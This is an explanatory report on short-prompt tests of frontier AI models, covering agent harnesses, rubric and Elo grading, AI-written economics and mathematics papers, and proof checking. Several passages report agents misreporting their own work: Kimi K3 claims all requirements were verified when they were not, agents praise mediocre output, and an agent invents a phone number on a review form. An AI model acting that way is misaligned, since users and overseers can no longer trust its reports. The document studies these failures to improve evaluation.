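# What frontier AI models produce from short prompts: research papers, interactive programs, hypotheses and fiction

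## What a short-prompt test is and how its results are graded

A short-prompt test gives a frontier model an instruction of a sentence to a paragraph and examines the finished work, which may be a research paper, a playable game, a web application or a story. A frontier model is one of the most capable language models available at a given date. The instruction leaves most decisions to the model. Such tests became practical only recently. The academic Ethan Mollick recalled in the newsletter One Useful Thing in February 2026 that, until late 2025, most people used language models through a chatbot, typing a question and reading the reply. The same models now also work as agents. An agent repeatedly uses tools, such as a code runner or a web browser, and responds to the results until it produces a final answer.

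The strongest models of December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks them first and second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues put Astra first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

Even the best models do well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder to a person, a pattern usually called the jagged frontier. *Sign of the future*, Mollick's April 2026 review of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in One Useful Thing, describes a typical case. The model turned a folder of old survey data into a paper with real references and sound statistics, but Mollick didn't find its hypothesis that interesting. It also produced a 101-page rulebook for a role-playing game. The rules seemed to make sense, but the prose was overwrought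 for page after page.

### From a sentence to a finished artefact

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a request. The software puts the user's sentence at the end of a list, after general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools (including a command line and a tool for keeping a plan), rules on which folders the agent may change, and the name of the folder it is working in. The model then either requests a tool or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the list and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of these calls. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, regardless of the quality of the work.

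A one-sentence request omits nearly everything a contractor would ask about, so the model has to supply the missing requirements. These can range from a small detail to most of the project. In July 2026 Mollick told two agents to prepare a seminar for "Monday the 21st", and according to One Useful Thing both worked out that the date fell in September, not August. The programmer Simon Willison left much more open when he asked Claude Fable for a game about a raccoon heist. He ruled out any further design questions and specified no technology, so the model chose the graphics library itself.

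In experiments that Anthropic published in March 2026, an engineer gave three agents a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. A planning agent expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. A second agent wrote the code. A third clicked through the running program as a user would and sent back a list of faults. When the engineer removed the planning agent in a later version, the coding agent started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features.

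The least reliable step is an agent's check of its own work. The Anthropic engineer found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in matters of taste such as visual design. The problem also occurs when requirements are exact. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 failed runs by the Chinese model Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. In 35 of those runs the agent wrote a final report, and each time it claimed that every requirement had passed verification. In one of them, the agent had to design a games console chip whose video output matched a reference pixel for pixel. It compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own simulation, measured no difference, and reported a perfect match. The grading program found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

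### Model, app and harness

Mollick distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse when they say "the AI". The model is the trained network, which supplies the knowledge, the reasoning and the prose. The app is the product a person opens, such as a website or a desktop program, and it determines which models, settings and files they can use. The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that connects the model to its tools. Claude Opus 4.6 is the same model in a chat window and in the programming tool Claude Code, but Claude Code's harness adds a virtual computer, a browser and a command line, which the model can use to write and test software for hours.

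The harness also determines what information the model has at each step, how the model learns of errors and when a run ends. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that a model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness feeds back in. Li and colleagues describe a task in which Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In two different harnesses, it wrote a command that left the image editor waiting forever. One harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout, which the model used to diagnose the fault and finish the job in 11 minutes. The other had no default time limit, so the model received no signal and the run expired after 40 minutes without a result.

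Differences like this can reverse a ranking. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in a harness called OpenHands, but Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38 in another called PI. They counted only one run per task, so some of the gap may be luck, though Claude's drop of 17 tasks is hard to explain that way. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model when models are of similar strength. Their evidence includes Claude Opus 4.5's scores on a set of software tasks, which were 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness.

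*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, tested three open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, and found that the harness mainly changed how many tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, were used. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A new generation of model can also matter more than the harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) records a rise from 49.0% to 73.2% in a single harness when Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harness seems to matter most when the models are similar in ability and the task is long, as in many short-prompt tests. Reports of those tests therefore need to name both the model and the harness.

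### Open-ended and verifiable tasks

A task is verifiable if a program can check the result, as a proof checker does for a proof written in a formal language and a test suite does for code. An open-ended task, such as "Find something interesting in these data" or any request for a story, has no reference answer and many acceptable results.

Open-ended work is hard to score partly because the words in the criteria have several legitimate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a "novel" idea. Reasonable people apply the word differently, but a model acting as judge has to settle on one reading. A second difficulty in Anthropic's design experiments was that Claude already had the qualities that are easiest to check. Its web pages did well by default on technical execution and usability, but they were bland rather than original.

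Most short-prompt tasks mix the two types. Anyone can check whether a game starts, but that check doesn't show whether it is fun. Even ordinary programming is partly open-ended. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues note in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the volunteers who maintain a software project would reject many solutions that pass all the tests. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index in October, therefore measures whether a maintainer would accept a solution. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that developers can train models on any task precise enough to check automatically, so high scores on such tasks can overstate how well a model does elsewhere.

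### Ways of grading

Machine checking is the cheapest and most repeatable grading method, but a test suite detects only the faults its writer thought of.

When no program can check the work, evaluators often write a rubric, a list of conditions that a grader marks as met or not met, and give it to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *GIM* (2026) calls for each item to be clear and measurable, test one thing, and not depend on the other items. The Anthropic engineer used a rubric for design because the question "is this design beautiful?" got inconsistent answers. The judge instead looked for a coherent whole and evidence of deliberate choices, and marked down stock patterns such as purple gradients over white cards. The coding agent also saw the criteria, and a phrase in them about "museum quality" made its designs more alike.

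These judges are more reliable on single rubric items than on overall marks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the best models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on items met and on items not met) of 94.7% for research reports and 89.4% for coding, compared with 94.5% and 90.5% for people. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test on financial tasks, giving the judge a rubric raised the correlation between its overall scores and those of human experts from 0.20 to 0.62, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, but the judge still scored the models' work too generously. Even an accurate judge can give misleading marks if the rubric is bad, and *Autorubric* (2026) lists as an open problem how to confirm that rubric items measure what they are meant to measure. A judge that sees only a finished paper also cannot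 tell whether the paper matches the code and logs behind it.

Blind comparison avoids absolute marks. A judge sees two works without knowing who or what produced them and picks the better one. Evaluators can then turn many such choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, the formula predicts A's average score against B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

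expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the comparisons. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The formula can show that a leaderboard lead is smaller than it looks. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1318 points and Claude Fable 5.2 1271 for interactive 3D scenes that human graders had rated. If those points follow the standard Elo scale, graders would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time. A rating also measures only preference between the works compared, so the preferred work may still be poor.

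Peer review, in which other researchers decide whether a paper deserves publication, is the usual test for science, but reviewers disagree and seldom rerun the work. Expert grading is less formal. A specialist reads or uses the result and says what is wrong with it. Experts notice things that nobody put in a rubric, as Mollick did with the dull hypothesis, but they are slow and expensive, and a single expert's judgment reflects one person's taste. Some tests combine methods. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses both rubrics and pairwise comparison in AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects with thousands of source files, to grade correctness, quality of analysis and presentation.

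### One long task, studied closely

Kapoor and colleagues argue for another approach, which they call open-world evaluation. It has five characteristic features, though a test need not have all of them. Evaluators set only one task or a few. Each task would take a person days or weeks. The agent works in a real setting rather than a sealed test environment. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human. The evidence comes mainly from close study of the agent's logs, rather than from an average score as in a benchmark.

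In the first trial, the team told an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded only the success. The logs showed that the agent had lost track of login details it already had, which led to one avoidable human intervention, and that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The team found the invented number only in a later round of review.

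Kapoor and colleagues concede that the method has limits. A single run cannot rank two models, because chance differences between runs may exceed the difference between the models. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the model did itself, the internet changes between tests, and logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. An open-world evaluation can establish that something is possible, but measuring how often it works requires repeated trials.

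### What "one prompt" can leave out

Even when a piece of work did come from one prompt, a reader needs five more facts to compare it with other work: what the model received besides the prompt, how many rounds of feedback followed, how many attempts people discarded, what budget the work used, and who judged it.

The central request behind Mollick's paper, to sort out the data, find and test a new hypothesis, and write the paper, fits in one sentence. The model also had hundreds of data files on crowdfunding that Mollick had gathered over years of research. Mollick used four prompts in all and also passed along comments on the draft from a second model, GPT-5.5 Pro. Mollick, who knows the subject well and knew that a model had written the paper, judged the result. Mollick does not give the cost or mention whether there were earlier attempts.

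Those last two omissions can matter a lot. If a model succeeds one time in five, a person who runs it ten times and shows only the best result has an 89% chance of showing a success (1 − 0.8^10, if the attempts are independent). Kapoor and colleagues disclose that they made two practice runs before the one they counted. As for budget, one of the Anthropic prompts reads, in full, "Build a fully featured DAW in the browser using the Web Audio API" (a DAW is a program for recording and mixing music). That prompt led to about four hours of work and cost $124. The iPhone app cost about $1,000. Building and submitting it cost $25, and most of the rest went to an agent that checked every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

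## Social-science papers written from data

Quantitative social science suits short-prompt tests because much of the work is programming. Researchers merge and clean data files, run statistical models and write up the results in a fairly standard format. It is harder to hand over the work of choosing a question worth asking and of showing that one thing caused another rather than merely occurring alongside it.

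### From old files to a finished paper

GPT-5.5 wrote Mollick's crowdfunding paper of April 2026 from four prompts, handling the programming well and the rest less well. It worked in Codex from statistical datasets, spreadsheets and Word documents that had sat unused for about a decade. Mollick didn't edit the text. He reports in One Useful Thing that the finished paper had no obvious errors, but he doesn't describe how he checked the references and statistics, or say whether he reran the analysis.

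Mollick objected to the dull hypothesis and also had doubts about causation. In survey data of this kind, people who behave differently usually differ in other ways too, and a statistical model can directly adjust only for recorded differences. GPT-5.5 used sophisticated methods to get around this problem, but Mollick still had "standard concerns". He would have been very happy with the paper as a second-year PhD project. Many students are writing their first original paper at that stage, and the standard is well below that of a leading journal.

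His June 2026 paper needed less input. Claude Fable 5 wrote it from one prompt and one piece of feedback. In the newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick called it the most sophisticated social-science paper he had yet seen from an AI, but he gave few other details. A reader of the newsletter asked GPT-5.5 Pro to review the paper, and it recommended a major revision, "mainly because the strongest claims are not the registered ones". This is a substantial complaint, because researchers register their hypotheses before they see the results so that they can't pick out whatever happens to fit. The reader, who had not read the whole paper, thought authors would normally fix such flaws during peer review.

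In a later test, *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (August 2026), the economist Jason Furman built Paperwright, a system based on Claude that works without human involvement once the prompt is written. It finds a question, gathers data, and records a time-stamped analysis plan before it produces any results. It then writes the paper, runs a simulated peer review, and withholds any paper containing a number it cannot trace to a source. Furman has posted five of its papers, each from a single unattended run.

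Paperwright can start from a one-line topic, but some of Furman's prompts are much more detailed. For a 65-page paper on whether the arrival of data centers raises local electricity prices, Furman wrote a long paragraph specifying the question, the main price data, two statistical estimators and a second method to check them against, and asked for a theoretical model with at least three propositions. The paper covers 182 US counties and finds no detectable change in household prices in the six years after a county's first data center opened, with an estimated fall of about 0.4% and a standard error of 0.7. In a second paper, on who buys US government debt, the planned test failed because the Treasury signals its borrowing in advance, which left no surprise to measure. The paper reported this failure, which is encouraging, but Furman says that nobody has verified any of the five papers and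 that they may contain mistakes.

Other researchers stay in charge throughout. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) directed Claude as it read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued from 2018 through October 2026. The share of papers that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% after it. ChatGPT ran an independent replication. Because a person chose the question and took responsibility for the answer, the study provides little evidence of what a model would do with a short prompt, but it shows how much of the labor a model can now take over.

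### A thousand policy papers from Zurich

Each of these tests involves a handful of papers at most, and most have only one judge. By contrast, Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) has produced about a thousand papers and has a fixed procedure for comparing them with human work. David Yanagizawa-Drott started it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, on the grounds that governments adopt a vast number of policies that nobody rigorously evaluates.

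According to a summary of the Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* methodology, Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, proposes research questions, downloads public data, writes the analysis code, and drafts the paper. If the data for a question are unavailable, the system is meant to switch questions rather than make anything up. Eleven models from seven other providers rank the ideas, audit the code and review the drafts. The reviews cover the research design, any theory, the tables and figures, and the prose, and end with simulated referee reports that Claude uses to revise the paper. Other programs check that the code reproduces the results and scan it for fabricated data. A paper that fails receives "virtual losses", which lower its rating as if it had lost to other papers.

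How much people contribute is less clear. In February 2026 Big Muddy Blog reported that the project's public files list seven questions that a user answers before each paper. They cover the policy area, the statistical method, modern or historical data, access codes for data sources, reviews by outside models, appetite for risk, and any other preferences. Yanagizawa-Drott said at the time that each paper needed at least some initial human input. But Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026), published in April, describes 651 of the papers as fully automated, with no human guidance. The process may have changed in between, or that description may leave out the opening questions. The difference matters because a person who picks the policy area and the method has already narrowed the research question.

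The finished papers enter a tournament against published articles. By April, it included 43 recent human-written articles, nine from the *American Economic Review*, one of the top five economics journals, and 34 from its sister journal on economic policy. An LLM judge compares pairs of papers blind. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because such judges can favor whichever text comes first. The judge comes from Google so that Claude never grades its own papers. Zampa (2026) reports in *Following the Crowd* that the judge's instructions reward new questions, credible methods and frankness about limitations, even when a study finds no effect. They penalize failed checks and shallow analysis.

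The tournament turns these verdicts into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed for matching video-game players. TrueSkill represents the quality of each paper as a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A win raises μ and a loss lowers it, with a bigger change when the result is a surprise, and σ generally shrinks as matches accumulate. The ranking uses a cautious score:

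score = μ − 3σ

Suppose one paper has a mean of 32 and an uncertainty of 5 after a few matches, while another has a mean of 30 and an uncertainty of 2 after many. The first scores 17 and the second 24, so a few lucky wins can't put a paper at the top.

In February 2026, the project's 264 AI papers won 3.5% of their matches against human work. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that by April the human papers were winning 82.9%, which leaves at most about 17% for the AI papers. The two rates are not directly comparable because the judge had changed from Gemini 3 Flash to the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and a different judge can produce a different win rate from the same papers.

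On April 13, Zampa recorded average Elo ratings of 1743 for 41 human papers and 1263 for 981 AI papers. Under the standard Elo formula, that 480-point gap gives an average AI paper about a 6% chance of beating an average human one. AI papers can win more often than that because quality varies within both groups, so a strong AI paper is sometimes compared with a weaker human one.

### Missing tests and severe errors

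A specialist in Chinese economic policy read nearly all of the 200-odd papers that the Zurich team had made public, and only a very few of the topics seemed worth pursuing. The specialist considered most of the papers to be at the level of a beginning graduate student and would have rejected them outright. Su (2026) quotes the researcher anonymously in *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？*, an article from the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily.

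The main criticism concerned the depth of the analysis, especially in papers that use difference-in-differences. This common method compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

If unemployment falls from 8% to 6% in a state with a new training program, and from 8% to 7% in a neighboring state without one, the extra fall of one percentage point is the program's estimated effect. The estimate is right only if unemployment would have followed the same trend in both states without the program. A careful analysis includes checks on whether the two states followed similar trends before the program, whether the result holds under other reasonable analysis choices, and whether the effect differs between groups or places. The researcher found that in the AI papers these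 checks were often missing or done only as a formality.

This complaint comes from one anonymous reader and, judging by the number of papers, seems to be about an early batch, since the project already had 264 in February. But it applies to much of the project's output. Li found that 74% of 912 APE papers relied mainly on difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers.

Li's own grading, by contrast, found no significant difference between the human and AI papers in robustness, meaning the checks on whether a result survives other reasonable choices. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored each paper from 1 to 5 with a rubric. The human papers averaged 4.38 overall and the AI papers 3.84, with the largest gap in explaining why an effect occurs. The later papers may have had more thorough robustness checks than the ones the specialist read, or the LLM judge may have given credit for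 robustness sections that contained only perfunctory tests. Li attributes about 71% of the total quality gap to the research ideas and 29% to the execution, but the second figure depends on the same judge.

Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague, Olaf Willner, have since run an AI verifier on 1,000 APE papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated the headline result. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes these figures from an article in The Economist. For comparison, the magazine arranged for Refine, a company that checks research, to review 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Refine used several frontier models and had a person look over the serious errors. One in ten papers had at least one grave error.

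The exercises that produced the 84% and 10% figures used different procedures, and a person screened the serious errors only in the second. An AI verifier working alone may raise false alarms and may also miss many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms. A missing robustness test is also an omission, so an AI judge could easily overlook one that an experienced economist would notice.

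According to the catalogue entry *Project APE* (2026), the Zurich team says that nobody has peer-reviewed the papers and that governments should not use them as evidence for policy.

### When people and agents get the same question

APE largely lets the model choose the research question, so its papers can lose because the idea is weak even when the statistics are good. Agents do much better in other studies, which fix the question in advance.

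Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the analysis of 48 social-science papers that other researchers had already reproduced. The agents received the raw data and a description of the method, and had to write the code themselves. For the three best agents, the new estimate had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. According to the passage that Cowen quotes, problems on the human side caused roughly as many of the discrepancies as problems with the AI, and the human share grew as the models got better.

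Agents can also extend a published analysis when they have its data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the files behind 4,452 articles from five economics journals. In 923 cases, it developed an extension that fitted the original article's goals and assumptions. It also flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, a count that does not separate trivial mismatches from serious ones. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

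The economist Serafin Grundl compared human economists and three AI systems more directly, on the same causal questions. Each system ran many times, so Grundl could compare distributions of answers. The abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*. The human and AI median estimates were generally similar. But separate runs of the same model differed substantially, so a user who runs an agent once may get an answer some distance from that model's median. The human estimates had wider tails, with a larger share far from the rest.

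An extreme estimate could be a mistake, or it could result from an unusual but defensible choice. Similar medians show that people and models tend to agree, but nobody knows the true effect in a real dataset, so both could be wrong in the same way.

Grundl then had three AI models (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) rank the work. Each reviewer compared the same 300 sets of four submissions, with one submission from a person and one each from Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Each submission included code and a written report. All three reviewers produced the same average ranking, with GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.3-Codex second, Opus 4.6 third and the human researchers last.

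Two of the reviewers ranked their own submissions along with the others. Opus 4.6 also put its own work third, so simple favoritism doesn't explain the order. But the reviewers could share a preference for the thorough, orderly reports that language models tend to write, and human reviewers might rank the same work differently. The similar medians are stronger evidence than the ranking because they don't depend on reviewers' preferences.

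These results don't necessarily contradict APE's, where an AI judge preferred the human papers by a wide margin, because the human work being compared was different. APE's papers compete with articles that have already passed peer review at selective journals, while Grundl's agents competed with individual economists' answers to a set task. Grundl's agents also didn't have to find an interesting question.

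### AI-assisted papers at the journals

AI tools are spreading quickly through the social sciences. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers in early 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that between 25% and 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by that summer. Submissions to journals and conferences grew less sharply than the number of working papers. Some journals, such as the *Journal of Econometrics*, now require authors to declare any AI use, but Wallsten found such statements in only about one in twenty NBER working papers.

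The economist Joshua Gans says he used OpenAI's o1-pro in late 2024 to turn an old, fairly unserious idea into a paper in under an hour. The journal *Economics Letters* published it. He then spent 2025 working through a list of undeveloped ideas as fast as possible with AI help. He skipped the usual seminars and colleagues' comments, submitted each paper once he was satisfied with it, and relied on journals to judge the results. Most of the papers he describes are theoretical, with mathematical models instead of data, so they test a different skill from Mollick's. They also involved far more than a short prompt.

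Journals accepted a few of Gans's papers, and a few better journals asked for revisions. No top journal accepted a paper, and several rejected his work. Gans had discarded many drafts before submission, so journals saw only the better ones.

Referees found errors that Gans had missed. He had checked the algebra carefully, but some papers made incomplete claims about equilibrium, the situation in which no participant gains by changing strategy. In the past he had relied on simple models that he could check against intuition, but the AI made it tempting to use more general mathematics, where that check no longer worked. He could repair each paper, but usually only one referee had spotted the problem, so some of these errors might have been published if the referees had been different.

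The referees also told him that some of the ideas weren't very significant. He had written about topics such as waiting at airports and leaving a theater, and had overestimated how interesting they were because the problems had been hard to solve. Before he used AI, getting stuck would have made him ask whether a project was worth finishing. He got stuck less often with AI, and he completed weaker projects and padded better ones with extra sections.

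Around the end of the year, Gans also gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro a single prompt and received a complete econometrics paper in 19 minutes and 10 seconds. ChatGPT rated the paper not yet publishable. Google's Gemini rated it scientifically coherent and likely publishable if someone carried out the proposed method. Gans could not tell whether the paper was sound or "complete nonsense".

Gans concluded that AI had been very useful during the year, but that the attempt to do fast research without much human input had failed. He doubts that better models alone would change this, because he saw no sign during the year that their judgment was catching up. The models of 2025 were much weaker than those of December 2026, so that part of his evidence is dated. But in a later post, he still maintained that he could easily recognize a high-quality paper and that none came without human input. He did not test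 this with a blind comparison. For 2026, he planned to keep using AI from the start of each project, but to seek more comments from colleagues and set every finished paper aside for at least a month before releasing it.

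## Mathematics and physics papers from a single question

Gans could not tell whether the econometrics paper that ChatGPT wrote in 19 minutes was sound. In pure mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes settle that question. There is also a very large collection of mathematics papers produced from single prompts.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted that collection of 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model had produced a proof the previous month about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

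### About 4,000 problems and 372 results

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on 372. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues the results in theoretical computer science and neighboring fields. Some problems have several papers. The catalogue lists one on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately, and others on related limits.

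The success rate per problem posed is:

372 / 4,000 = 0.093, or about 9%

Many of these results are partial. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. That is a very high rate for questions mathematicians had left open, but a mathematician who put one similar question to the model should still expect no full solution about 16 times in 17. The paper also notes that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. A different selection of problems could explain much of the gap.

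Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with one case where it fails. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument, so the model did more than search for exceptions.

The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, and the model tried each problem once, OpenAI paid roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per result, for about 11 attempts. This is still small compared with the work people had put into some of the problems. Willison quotes Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours, on and off over 24 years, on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about routes through networks that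 is number 180 in OpenAI's list.

Two results did not follow the standard procedure. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, and the other is a case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. For nearly all the rest, readers cannot check OpenAI's account of the prompting, because the company published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. An unpublished prompt could be one sentence or several pages with hints about the method. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

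The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew neither the failure rate nor whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it after feedback from a proof checker. The figure of 4,000 problems largely resolves the first complaint, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't address the second.

### One result step by step

One of the papers is about the vertex cover problem, which can be understood without mathematical training. In a museum whose corridors meet at junctions, a guard standing at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. The problem is to watch every corridor with as few guards as possible. Trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical, since a museum with 100 junctions has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible arrangements.

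A simple shortcut quickly gives a reasonable answer. The museum picks an unwatched corridor, puts a guard at each end, and repeats this until every corridor has a guard. If this takes k rounds, the museum hires 2k guards.

The shortcut never uses more than twice the minimum. No two of the k chosen corridors share a junction, because a guard placed for the first would already be watching the second. Every valid arrangement needs a guard on each of those k corridors, and one guard can't cover two of them. So even the best arrangement has at least k guards, which gives:

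guards hired = 2k ≤ 2 × the smallest possible number

The factor of two can really occur. In a museum with a single corridor, the shortcut hires two guards where one would do.

The model proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a result no more than 1.9 times the minimum, or any other fixed multiple below two. A fast method with such a guarantee would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and logistics, and most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist. If they are right, the crude shortcut's guarantee is close to the best that any fast method can offer.

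Proofs of this kind usually start with a yes-or-no problem already known to be NP-hard and convert each instance into a museum. If the answer is yes, some number of guards, m, is enough for the museum. If the answer is no, the museum needs at least, for example, 1.95m. A method guaranteed to stay within 1.9 times the minimum would use at most 1.9m guards in the first case and at least 1.95m in the second, so counting the guards would solve the original problem. The difficult part is to build museums with a gap between the two cases and to push that gap arbitrarily close to a factor of two.

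Researchers already knew that this limit would follow from the Unique Games Conjecture, but nobody had proved the conjecture. The model proved it in another paper and also proved the vertex cover result directly from older, established theorems. An error in the conjecture's proof would therefore not affect the vertex cover result.

### The three withdrawn papers

Other papers in the release lacked this protection. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used.

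A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. It is easy to miss and can invalidate a proof. Suppose a proof needs two equal quantities to cancel. If a sign error turns a − a into a + a, the result is 2a instead of 0, and every later step that relied on the zero fails.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying which results each paper depends on. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that it was no surprise for one error to spread through three papers, and suspected that readers would find more. The withdrawals were 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that count was taken after one day, so it is weak evidence of the final error rate. Leech and colleagues regard the 14 repairs as normal for research at this level, but Constantin reports that one mathematician who had worked on Navier-Stokes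 doubted that anyone had properly checked all the results.

Dependence between new papers also affects one of the most important results in the release, on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. The problem is whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and another in fractions, x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000. A computer that tries one fraction after another will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there is none, it will search forever, and the user will never know whether to keep waiting.

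Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide the question for whole numbers. The natural way to extend this to fractions was to find equations that pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. Anyone could then restate a question about whole numbers as one about fractions, so an algorithm for fractions would contradict the 1970 result. But nobody had found such equations. The model's 62-page proof avoids this obstacle by not defining the whole numbers. However, it relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10.

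### What a proof checker establishes

A formal proof check removes much of this uncertainty. In Lean, the programming language that OpenAI used, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the earlier steps, the definitions and a few basic axioms. If any step fails, for example because of a wrong sign, the kernel rejects the proof, however plausible that step looks to a reader.

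Fewer than half the October results have a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42% a few days after the release, and the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) gives about 45% of the papers. OpenAI has promised to add more and warns that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems. OpenAI's smaller August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, has a Lean proof of every result. People wrote up the arguments with the help of the model that had found them, and the model then produced the Lean proofs.

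The alternative is expert review, which is slower and less certain. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by leading specialists. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI first thought one of the model's proofs was probably correct but later judged it wrong. It considered at least five of the ten likely to be right.

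A complete Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement is true. People still have to decide whether that statement matches the paper's claim. For example, there are no even prime numbers greater than 2, so any conclusion about "every even prime number greater than 2" is technically true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. In Mathlib, the shared mathematics library that most Lean users rely on, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a formal statement containing a fraction may cover cases that the author never meant to include. Readers also have to check that the code contains no extra assumptions and no unfinished steps, which Lean allows authors to mark with the word "sorry".

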